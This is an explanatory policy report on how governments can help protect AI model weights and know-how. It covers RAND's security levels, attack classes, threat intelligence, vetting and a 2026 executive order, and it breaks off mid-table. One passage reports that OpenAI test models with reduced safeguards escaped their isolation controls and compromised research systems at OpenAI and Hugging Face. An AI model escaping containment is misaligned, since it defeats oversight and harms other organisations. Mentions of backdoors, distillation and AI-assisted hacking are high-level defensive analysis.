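# Government policy levers for AI security: operational security, research incentives and intellectual property enforcement

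## What can governments do about AI security, and why not leave it to the companies?

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the knowledge used to build them, from theft, tampering and sabotage. The companies that develop the systems do most of this work. Governments have a stake because a stolen model can harm people who never dealt with the company that lost it, and because many states now regard frontier models (the most capable of their time) as strategic assets. In December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that foreign intelligence services are actively targeting AI companies, as Lotz (2026) reported in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*.

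### What there is to protect

A trained AI model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing hardware can run the model. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, calculates that a model with a trillion weights takes up a few terabytes. A file that size is small enough to steal but large enough to notice leaving a data centre. Brundage considers weights the most promising thing to secure because almost nobody needs to handle the file directly, not even most of the company's own researchers.

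Algorithmic insights, the methods and design know-how that make AI systems better, are much harder to contain. An engineer can remember one and explain it in a sentence or two, and engineers often change employers.

Access to a running model is also valuable. A rival can send it questions over the internet, as customers do, then collect the answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The rival's model acquires some of the original's abilities without any file leaving the company. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused China-based AI companies of doing this to American frontier models.

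Some developers deliberately publish their models' weights. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it. The NTIA, a telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, uses the term "open foundation model" for potentially dangerous open-weight models, such as those that could substantially help a non-expert to make a biological weapon or automate powerful cyberattacks.

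Theft gets most of the attention. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who led an influential RAND study of weight security, adds two other dangers, malicious modification and sabotage. An intruder might plant a backdoor, a hidden flaw that stays dormant until the intruder uses it, or might put the data centre out of action. The consultancy Gladstone AI described ways to disable a data centre that would cost less than 20,000 dollars, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

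A thief who steals a model can also run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says this could lead to faster cyberattacks and new pandemics. It puts the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it at 10 hours, down from 9.7 months in 2022. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that companies' unreleased models, which are more advanced than their products, matter more to a foreign state than anything on sale.

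### Three levers

Governments can influence a company's operational security, meaning the technical, physical and personnel measures that protect its systems and secrets. They can lower the company's costs by helping with these measures, for example through warnings about attackers, test break-ins and background checks on staff. They can also require the measures by law and penalize companies that leave them out.

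Governments can also pay for research, either in advance or as a reward for results. This makes it worthwhile for a company or university to do work that it could not profitably sell.

The remaining lever is the enforcement of intellectual property law and related areas, such as contract law and export controls. Enforcement discourages people from taking what belongs to others. It also gives owners a reason to improve their security, because trade secret law protects commercially valuable information only as long as its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret.

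### Why a company underinvests in its own protection

Companies may not need government intervention to secure their AI. A frontier developer's model weights are among its most valuable assets, and it has the money and engineers to guard them. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, give this as the case against intervention and add that several developers have published security commitments without any law requiring them to. Developers have also acted on this incentive by recruiting former intelligence staff, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

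When a model is stolen, its developer bears only part of the loss. Economists call the harm to others an externality, and a hypothetical example shows how it affects security spending. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and everyone else $40 billion, and a measure costing $1 billion a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 2%. That reduction is worth 0.03 × $10 billion = $0.3 billion a year to the developer, which therefore has no financial reason to buy the measure. For society as a whole, the reduction is worth 0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion a year, or $0.5 billion more than the measure costs.

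*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a formal model of companies that deploy capable AI, generalizes this argument. If a breach has probability *p* and costs the company *L*, the total expected damage is (1 + *e*) × *p* × *L*, where *e* is the harm to outsiders as a multiple of the company's own loss. In the example, *e* is 4. The developer will buy this reduction in risk at any price up to 0.3 billion a year, and society should want it at any price up to 1.5 billion, so there is a case for government action only if the price is between those two figures. At 2 billion, the measure would cost more than the damage it prevents. At 1 billion, a developer that stood to lose more than about 33 billion from a theft would buy it on its own.

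Within that range, a government could change the developer's decision in several ways. It could pay the developer 0.7 billion a year, which just covers the shortfall. Outsiders gain 1.2 billion from the measure, so they would still benefit overall even if their taxes funded the whole subsidy. The government could instead make the developer liable for the other 40 billion, or order the measure and let the developer bear the cost.

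Nobody knows the real value of *e*. Mitch and colleagues point out that nuclear and electric power have a record of how security lapses can harm the public, while AI has hardly any. The company's own loss may also be smaller than it looks. Brundage notes that the public may never learn of a hack, in which case customers and national security suffer while the company faces no consequences. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors for use in a war, which would not change the company's profits in peacetime.

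The arithmetic leaves out the race between developers. When a company protects its weights and compartmentalises its insights, fewer employees can work with the weights and fewer people look at each problem. When Brundage was writing, in 2025, no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He argues that none of them could alone sustain a measure that slowed research by half. Nevo makes the same point about heavy spending on security that rivals do not match. If a common rule required every competitor to adopt the measure, none would lose ground to the others, and the measure would set each company back less than if it had acted alone. But a national rule does not bind developers abroad, and Mitch and colleagues warn that strict American requirements could favour Chinese developers who face none, as well as large companies over small ones.

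The limited public information about the companies' security fits the argument. OpenAI and Anthropic are both at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to a *Financial Times* investigation summarised in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that improving security would require cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and reducing employees' access. Those steps could slow development. Still, low ratings alone are weak evidence of neglect, because a determined state is hard to keep out however much a company spends.

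The same gap exists for research, because a company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. For example, a method for detecting tampered weights might cost 100 million dollars to develop and save each of five developers 60 million. It would be worth 300 million to the industry but only 60 million to the company that paid for it, so no company would pay. The company could try to sell the method, but buyers can often learn enough from a published description to build their own. Brundage gives this as a standard reason why governments fund research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies it to research that would reduce AI's harms to third parties, which companies may have too little reason to fund.

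*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses a game-theoretic model to show that companies can spend too much or too little on safety. One provider sells access to its AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. The provider decides how much to spend on making the AI model safer, then negotiates a fee with each business, and the businesses can add their own safety training. Competition generally drives the businesses to spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because it recovers only part of the value of its safety work through fees. In this setting, a legal minimum raises safety investment, but a strict one cuts profits and may drive the provider out of the market. The paper covers everyday errors, such as toxic or unqualified answers, but not catastrophes,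 where outsiders presumably bear a larger share of the harm.

Governments also know things about foreign intelligence services' plans that no company can buy. Specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (2026) placed sharing such intelligence with AI developers among the field's ten most important priorities, although the organisers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks. Governments would have this reason to get involved even if a theft harmed only the companies themselves. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) goes further, arguing that the US government must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility and no longer as a private business decision.

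### The American toolbox

*AI Policy Levers* (March 2021) is the broadest survey of what the US government can do under existing law. Fischer, Leung and colleagues wrote it at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of the University of Oxford. They describe ten levers and rank them by how likely the government was to use each one on AI for national security reasons.

| Lever, from most to least likely | What it does | Judgement in 2021 |
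|---|---|---|
| Federal research funding | Pays for research through grants and contracts | In use, more likely to follow |
| Foreign investment restrictions | Limit foreign stakes in US companies | In use, more likely to follow |
| Export controls | Limit which technologies may leave the country | In use, more likely to follow |
| Visa vetting | Limits visas for students and workers in key fields | In limited use, more plausible |
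| Expanded visa pathways | Bring in more foreign specialists | Major reform unlikely |
| Secrecy orders | Stop the disclosure of patent applications | Perhaps in isolated use |
| Prepublication screening | Invites researchers to submit papers for review | Unlikely unless security fears rise substantially |
| Defense Production Act | Compels companies to supply goods and services for national defence | Unlikely unless security fears rise substantially |
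| Antitrust enforcement | Constrains powerful companies, or spares them | Unlikely for security reasons |
| "Born secret" doctrine | Classifies a whole field of knowledge in advance | Very unlikely unless security fears rise substantially |

The ranking is subjective, as Fischer and colleagues acknowledge, and it is based on likelihood, so a lever near the top may not work better than one near the bottom. The review also leaves out intellectual property law, which it treats as an indirect influence, and doesn't list helping companies with their security. Many of the levers it lists are ways to stop knowledge or people from moving.

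The top of the ranking has held up well. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, cites the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which added billions of dollars for research, and the controls on semiconductor exports to China that followed in October. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) also uses federal money as a lever, telling agencies to limit AI-related funding to states whose AI rules might make that funding less effective. The Defense Production Act was used sooner than its low ranking suggested. In an October 2023 order, President Biden invoked it to make developers of the largest models report on their training runs and on how they protected the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

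One of the more striking interventions since then was an informal request, which is on nobody's list of policy levers. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the release of a new model at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). Fischer and colleagues had considered only formal powers.

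### The habit of openness

Many of the older levers date from the Cold War, when the state dominated sensitive fields such as nuclear physics and cryptography. In AI, private companies lead the research, and researchers post results online almost as soon as they have them, often with the code and sometimes with the weights. Fischer and colleagues expected this culture to weaken any attempt to control publication. Openness lets outsiders, including adversaries, check and build on the work.

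Operational security conflicts with researchers' habit of sharing their work mainly when it extends to insights, because a company can only protect its methods by stopping its researchers from talking about them. It can secure its model weights and still publish its methods. This is partly why Brundage would concentrate on weights, and he expects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much.

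In research funding, the conflict can be between two agencies of the same government. CSET gives the example of the National Science Foundation, which supports open research on its scientific merit, while the Department of Defense imposes security restrictions on the same research community. Publicly funded work on AI security does the most good when every developer can read the results, but some attackers will read them too.

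Intellectual property enforcement also strains the norm of openness. Publishing a method ends its protection as a trade secret, so companies have a legal incentive to publish less. Enforcement can also target models that their makers have already released for free. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, referring to Chinese open-weight models, warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that complaints about state-backed products sold below cost belong in trade law, which requires evidence of underpricing and injury. If an open-weight model were found to rely on illicit distillation, a ruling against its maker would not retrieve the copies others had already downloaded.

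The benefit of secrecy depends on how long a lead lasts. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in a few months, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes that developers decide on each release by demonstrated safety instead of treating openness as a goal in itself. At that pace, the case for heavy protection is strongest for the newest models and weakens as open alternatives to them arrive.

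## How well protected are the leading AI developers?

The usual scale for judging how well a developer protects its model weights comes from the research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security staff, security specialists and employees of frontier AI companies. The scale rests largely on their judgement. It covers only the theft and copying of weights, so a company with a high rating could still be exposed to sabotage or tampering.

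### Five classes of attack and five levels of protection

RAND sorts attacks into five operational capacity (OC) classes, from OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Each security level (SL) is the protection a company needs against the class with the same number. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Rough size of such an attack | Examples of what the level adds |
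|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with inside access | Central storage of weights, restricted software for every use of them, a programme against insider threats |
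| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on suppliers |

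The strongest cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. A company could therefore be safe from most state hacking and still lose its model weights to a state that wanted them badly enough.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that any technology company could adopt. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks at that level. SL3 addresses insiders mainly by letting fewer people reach the weights and making the rest work through software that makes the file hard to copy. At SL4, the company relies on hardware instead of software at the most critical points, for example through confidential computing, in which a processor works on data inside a protected area that the rest of the machine cannot read.

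Hardware can also cap the rate at which data leaves the system. If the weights take up two terabytes and the cap is one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days to extract them all, which gives the defenders time to notice. The experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap in practice, while others thought it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

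They agreed closely on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but less on each higher level. At the extremes, some believed that the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND therefore hedges its definitions. It says that a system at SL4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, but only that someone "could plausibly" claim the same of a system at SL5.

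### Thirty-eight ways in

To decide what each level should require, RAND drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Fifteen are ordinary hacking techniques, which involve running unauthorised code, stealing login details, or breaking or bypassing the access control system. Another five are specific to AI, such as exploiting flaws in machine-learning software or reconstructing a model from its answers. Three concern eavesdropping and access to networks with no outside connection.

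The remaining fifteen have little to do with hacking in the usual sense. Seven involve physical access, from planting a device to an armed break-in. Three go through suppliers, and five target people, for example through bribery, extortion or placing a job candidate. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 against real organisations.

The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector would be for each class of attacker against an average technology company. If a vector scored above 1 for a class, the defence against it was included in the matching level. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight. The scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

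### Why the high levels are hard to reach

An AI developer has to block every route to its model weights, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 38 independent routes and the developer blocks each one 98% of the time. The chance that all of them hold is 0.98^38, or about 46%. Raising the rate to 99.9% increases that chance to 0.999^38, or about 96%, but requires making every defence twenty times less likely to fail.

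One neglected route can greatly weaken overall security. If the defences on 37 routes each have a 99.9% chance of holding and those on one route have a 50% chance, the chance that all hold is about 48%, hardly better than in the first case. RAND likewise argues that spending more on protection against hacking does not make up for a gap in physical security, and that a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can undo all the other protections.

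The 46% figure assumes that the 38 routes fail independently. In a real company, one weakness, such as a careless administrator with access to everything, may open many routes at once. If a company blocks each route 98% of the time, its chance of blocking all 38 could be anywhere from 24%, if no two ever fail at the same time (1 − 38 × 0.02), to 98%, if they always fail together. Shared weaknesses are common, which suggests that 46% is too low on this count.

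The sum is also too pessimistic because most vectors are only steps in an attack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a real attack will typically chain several together. If an attacker must get past three independent defences, and each stops 98% of attempts, only 8 attempts in a million succeed. This is the reasoning behind defence in depth, and RAND requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. But if all eight layers trust the same administrator's account, anyone who controls that account can get past all of them.

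Other omissions make the calculation too optimistic. Attackers look for the weakest route and can try again. If the defences have a 96% chance of holding in each campaign, they have about a 68% chance of holding through ten. The list of 38 is also incomplete, since RAND assumes that states have methods nobody else has discovered. The figures therefore don't measure the actual risk at any company, but they do show why the cost rises so steeply from one level to the next.

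### What it would take to reach SL5

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. This is one reason for proposals for a national programme to reach it. The main technical obstacle is that companies want to sell access to their models. Stored weights can be kept on a network with no outside connection, under rules that stop even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out, but a model that serves customers has to receive questions and send back answers all day.

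RAND recommended developing a device to protect AI model weights, similar to the hardware security modules that banks and others use to protect encryption keys. A hardware security module performs calculations with a key but never releases it. The AI equivalent would take in a question and return an answer while keeping the weights inside.

A standard for SL5 followed in 2026. It builds on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security and privacy controls for federal systems. The catalogue includes controls on access, physical protection, personnel and supply chains, among others, and organisations choose and adapt those that fit their systems. Government contractors and their auditors already know it, which should make an SL5 standard easier to apply and check than a new scheme. However, the catalogue was written for information systems in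 general, and many SL5 measures are specific to model weights.

To reach SL5 on the RAND benchmark, a company would have to disable most communication at the hardware level, inspect devices routinely and rigorously, and verify key hardware components by mathematical proof. It would buy hardware and software only from extremely reliable sources or make them itself. It would also put security ahead of keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

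Some security measures are hard to add to a data centre that is already full of servers, because shielding rooms against leaking electronic signals, separating networks and controlling who enters all affect the building's design. Secure chips also take time to design, test and manufacture. A company that waits until its models are dangerous enough to justify SL5 will therefore start too late. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may one day need the highest levels to plan now for buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if they will not finish for years.

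### Protecting know-how

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights. They held a workshop with 20 experts, identified 44 attack vectors and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. These levels are in addition to those for weights, so a company could aim for level 4 for its weights, for example, and level 2 for its insights.

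An insight is harder to contain than a file of weights, partly because it exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads. The transformer design, which underlies today's language models, is simple enough that someone could have given it away in an overheard phone call. A cap on outgoing data helps protect weights, but it doesn't stop someone from revealing an insight in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its best ideas are the hardest to steal.

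Six of the 44 vectors are new and specific to insights. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, recruiting or questioning former employees, and drawing out information in casual conversation. The experts worried most about people, including employees who accidentally give something away at a conference or a party. They judged several vectors feasible even for amateurs, because those attacks depend more on the victim's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI tools can also leak insights. For example, a coding assistant with access to the entire codebase might show an engineer work they don't have permission to see.

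The main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person, team and computer system holds only part of the knowledge. ISL1 and ISL2 require little beyond ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, separated networks and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect these two levels to reduce productivity more than protecting model weights would, because the restrictions affect everyday work.

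Whether that is worth it depends on what a thief could do with the insight. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method isn't a model that can be run, but someone with enough computing power, data and engineers can use it to improve one model after another. The study leaves companies to decide which insights, if any, deserve this treatment. Some will lose their value within weeks because somebody else will have the same idea.

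### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

A *Financial Times* investigation published on 4 December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The ratings came from two people familiar with security reviews of the companies, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Whether a company has fully reached SL3 matters for protection against criminals and disgruntled employees, but much less for protection against states, which starts at SL4.

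Anthropic disputed how the newspaper characterised the reviews and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating, because outsiders cannot see many of the measures that separate SL2 from SL3, such as who may approve access to the weights. A sensible company would not disclose them. But a rating made without access could be too high as well as too low, since reviewers can miss a forgotten copy of the weights as easily as a good defence.

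According to Faisal, Anthropic said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It said its current safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic added that no frontier developer meets that standard, and that it is investing heavily to reach it.

Companies know their own systems best but have reasons to present them favourably, so their admissions of weakness are more believable than their reassurances. Anthropic's report is less informative about OpenAI, since Anthropic is unlikely to have inspected a competitor's defences. It still agrees with the outside reviews on the main point, that Anthropic cannot count on stopping a capable state. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies'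 spending on security does not match what they say about the risks. In her view they could do much more, and governments should require it.

### The Hacktron break-in

In 2026, three researchers at Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of a model made by its rival Anthropic, as reported in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. They combined a flaw in another company's software with one in OpenAI's login system to take over an employee's account, and from there they reached an internal store of OpenAI's code. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, reports that they reached the code less than 72 hours after they began investigating the first flaw.

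The researchers avoided looking at sensitive information and proved they had access by proposing a harmless change to the code. They then reported the flaws, and OpenAI fixed its part of the problem about 14 hours after the first report and paid a $6,500 reward.

Nobody reached any model weights, so the break-in does not show that a thief could have taken them. It is more relevant to algorithmic insights, many of which are in code. The operation was also small by RAND's measures. Three people working for three days is closer to OC2 (a single professional with several weeks) than to OC3 (a ten-person team), although the researchers had begun looking for flaws at AI companies some months earlier. On the other hand, OpenAI had a reward scheme that gave the researchers a reason to come forward, and it responded quickly. Both are part of SL2.

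AI's role may matter more in the long run. The researchers first used an older Claude model, which found a flaw but could not turn it into a reliable attack. Bradbury reports that when Anthropic released a newer model, the researchers had a working attack overnight. RAND classifies attackers by their people, time and money, and attackers can now do more with the same resources than they could in 2024. If a small team with a good model can do what used to take ten professionals several months, a company that has met the SL3 list may no longer have SL3 protection.

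Known incidents are a poor guide to how often attackers succeed. The Hacktron case is public because the researchers chose to disclose it. According to GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*, a hacker got into an OpenAI staff forum in 2023 and obtained internal secrets, and the company told its employees but not the public. The breach became public only when the *New York Times* reported it. A state that had copied a model would have good reason to keep it secret, and the developer might not know about the theft.

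### Does a level measure security or compliance?

Each security level has a definition and a benchmark, which are easy to confuse. A system meets the definition of SL3 if it will probably stop crime syndicates and insiders. The SL3 benchmark is a list of measures that experts expect to produce this outcome. A company could adopt every measure and still fail against a real attacker, because it implemented some of them badly or because the attacker exploited a weakness the list doesn't cover. Another company might be secure by different means and get a poor rating.

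RAND anticipated this objection and warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that an overly prescriptive list can distract an organisation from its particular needs. It also notes that US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. The risk of distraction grows if customers, investors or regulators start to reward the rating itself, because a company then gains more from measures that reviewers can see than from measures that would hinder an attacker.

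The lists partly address this by requiring companies to test their defences. SL3 calls for break-in attempts by an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design. At SL4 the company must also try to steal its own weights. For the lower levels, such tests can closely resemble real attacks, since a company with billions in revenue can afford to hire ten professionals to try to break in for several months. No test can reproduce an operation with 1,000 specialists, a billion dollars and techniques that nobody outside the attacking state has seen. A claim to be secure at SL5 would therefore rest mainly on the list and on expert opinion about it.

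## What help can governments give companies in protecting their systems?

Companies can buy most of what they need to reach SL3. To keep out the best state agencies, they also need things that only governments have, such as intercepted messages about planned attacks and the legal power to investigate spies. A government can offer these without requiring anyone to accept them. A company that accepts still has to contribute something, mostly information, staff time and access to its models.

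### What companies cannot buy

Threat intelligence is information about who plans to attack and how. An agency might learn from intercepted messages that a foreign service has rented certain servers or set up a front company to approach AI engineers. It would remove anything that could reveal its source and pass on the rest, so that the company could block the servers and warn its staff. The September 2026 warning on distillation was a public and fairly general example. More specific warnings are often secret, so a company needs employees with security clearances and a secure place to read them. Those employees may have to act on a warning without telling colleagues why.

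US agencies may not know enough to help companies well. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that the agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion centre. In other fields, fusion centres bring together analysts from several agencies to combine what they know.

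Governments can help companies with counterintelligence, which means finding and stopping foreign spies. A company can monitor its own computers and offices, but it cannot tap a phone, search a home or trace a visitor's contacts with a foreign government. Government agencies with those powers depend on companies to report suspicious approaches. The agencies may also ask a company to keep employing a suspect while they gather evidence, which leaves the company exposed.

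Any employer can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but a government can also search its intelligence files, which might expose someone using a false identity. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors in 2026 that people had already sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

Vetting is difficult mainly because spies are rare. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees work for a foreign service, and that a check catches 80% of spies but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag 4 spies and about 100 innocent people. If the company checked only the 300 employees who can reach its weights or most valuable methods, it would wrongly flag about 6, few enough to investigate each case properly. This favours vetting by risk, which *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) recommends so that American developers can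 keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad. Nevo notes that deeper screening may require exceptions to employment law, for which the rules on nuclear plants offer a precedent.

Governments can also test a company's defences with methods that no commercial tester has, such as exploiting software flaws known only to an intelligence agency. The company has to let officials attack its systems and then fix the weaknesses they find. A classified test of the model itself instead shows whether the model could, for example, break into well-protected networks. That mainly helps the model's potential victims, although the company also learns how much security the model needs.

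A government laboratory running such tests would need better containment than OpenAI had. During OpenAI's internal tests, models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research systems and those of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

Governments could also share their long experience of building rooms that leak no electronic signals and devices that resist tampering. Nevo points out that the US government has held back some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. To release it, officials would have to accept that foreign states might study it in commercial products. Companies would have to bring in government experts while still designing their chips and buildings.

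### Hiring from the agencies

Companies can at least hire people who used to work in counterintelligence. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. It also reports pay of $500,000 for former intelligence officers. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes a former NSA director. Constantin adds that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for roles that monitor its own staff, and that even senior vice-presidents at Meta need prior approval to enter its Superintelligence Lab building.

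These hires bring experience and contacts, but former officers no longer receive new intelligence reports. The agencies also lose people who could have helped every company, including those that cannot afford such salaries.

### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that covers several of these services. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

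Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already tests for biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with major developers.

The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government can choose together. These partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can then look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the model. The 30-day period ends with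 the release to partners, so the public may have to wait much longer. Less than two weeks before this version, Trump had declined to sign a draft with a 90-day period, and Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two texts.

Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and on how the government uses and discloses what it receives. Presumably, officials may not pass a model's details to competitors or use them for unrelated purposes, and agencies must guard against theft by their own employees. The order leaves the specific requirements to the framework.

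It also doesn't specify what form "access" would take. If the government received a copy of the weights, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. If officials instead sent questions to a model on the company's servers, the company could see the questions and learn what the classified benchmark measures. The company would object to the first arrangement and the government to the second, so access would largely depend on whether they can find a compromise, such as government-controlled hardware inside the company's data centre.

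Another part of the order deals with software flaws, which AI models can now find in large numbers. It gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and CISA, 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators. Participants would coordinate their searches for flaws, confirm which are real, decide which to fix first and distribute the fixes. Davis Wright Tremaine compares the clearinghouse to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, in which a small group of companies used a restricted model to find thousands of flaws before they became public.

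AI developers would benefit from a clearinghouse because they run a lot of other people's software. The Hacktron team got into OpenAI partly through a flaw in another company's product, the sort of flaw a clearinghouse could help fix early. But a central list of unfixed flaws would be very valuable to an attacker, so the clearinghouse would need strong protection.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models. This clause limits how officials may read that section, but Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president could still sign a different order.

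It also does not stop officials from applying pressure, as when the administration asked OpenAI that same month to restrict a model's release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether the government might use early access to win concessions from developers. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expect no penalties for companies that stay out, but say those companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

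### What has happened since August

The White House said it had finished its framework for testing AI models by the 1 August deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Days later, lawmakers criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*). The framework was still unpublished in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

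The NSA has a key role in the testing. Its deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). That sounds broader than the order, which provides for access only to covered frontier models. The reason may be practical, since the agency can hardly tell which models are above the threshold without testing some that are below it.

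Without a list of participants or a count of tested models, outsiders cannot judge whether the programme works. Britain's AI Security Institute also runs voluntary tests of frontier models before release. Levi and colleagues consider its role more institutionalised than the American framework's.

### Guidance from the NSA

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), part of the annual defence law, took effect in December 2025. It gives the NSA's AI Security Center, which the agency set up in 2023, the added task of developing guidance to defend AI technologies against theft by hostile states.

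The NSA must identify weaknesses in advanced AI that expose it to theft or sabotage. It must also identify which parts of the supply chain and development process would most help a hostile state that gained access to them. Its guidance must cover the whole course of an attack, from detection to recovery. The NSA may work with companies and researchers on a voluntary basis and may give them computing resources.

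Companies do not have to follow the guidance. Section 6601 requires the NSA to publish it but sets no deadline. The NSA can meet this requirement by issuing the guidance in classified form to recipients it chooses, so some companies may have received it even if no public version ever appears.

RAND's lists of attack methods and defences are already public, so the NSA could add most by explaining what foreign services are doing. But it is also most likely to classify that information, and a small developer without staff who hold security clearances might then get only general advice.

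### A national sprint to SL5

Nevo proposes a much larger programme, a five-part national "sprint" to make SL5 possible. The National Security Council and the White House's science office would coordinate it over two to three years.

| Part | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
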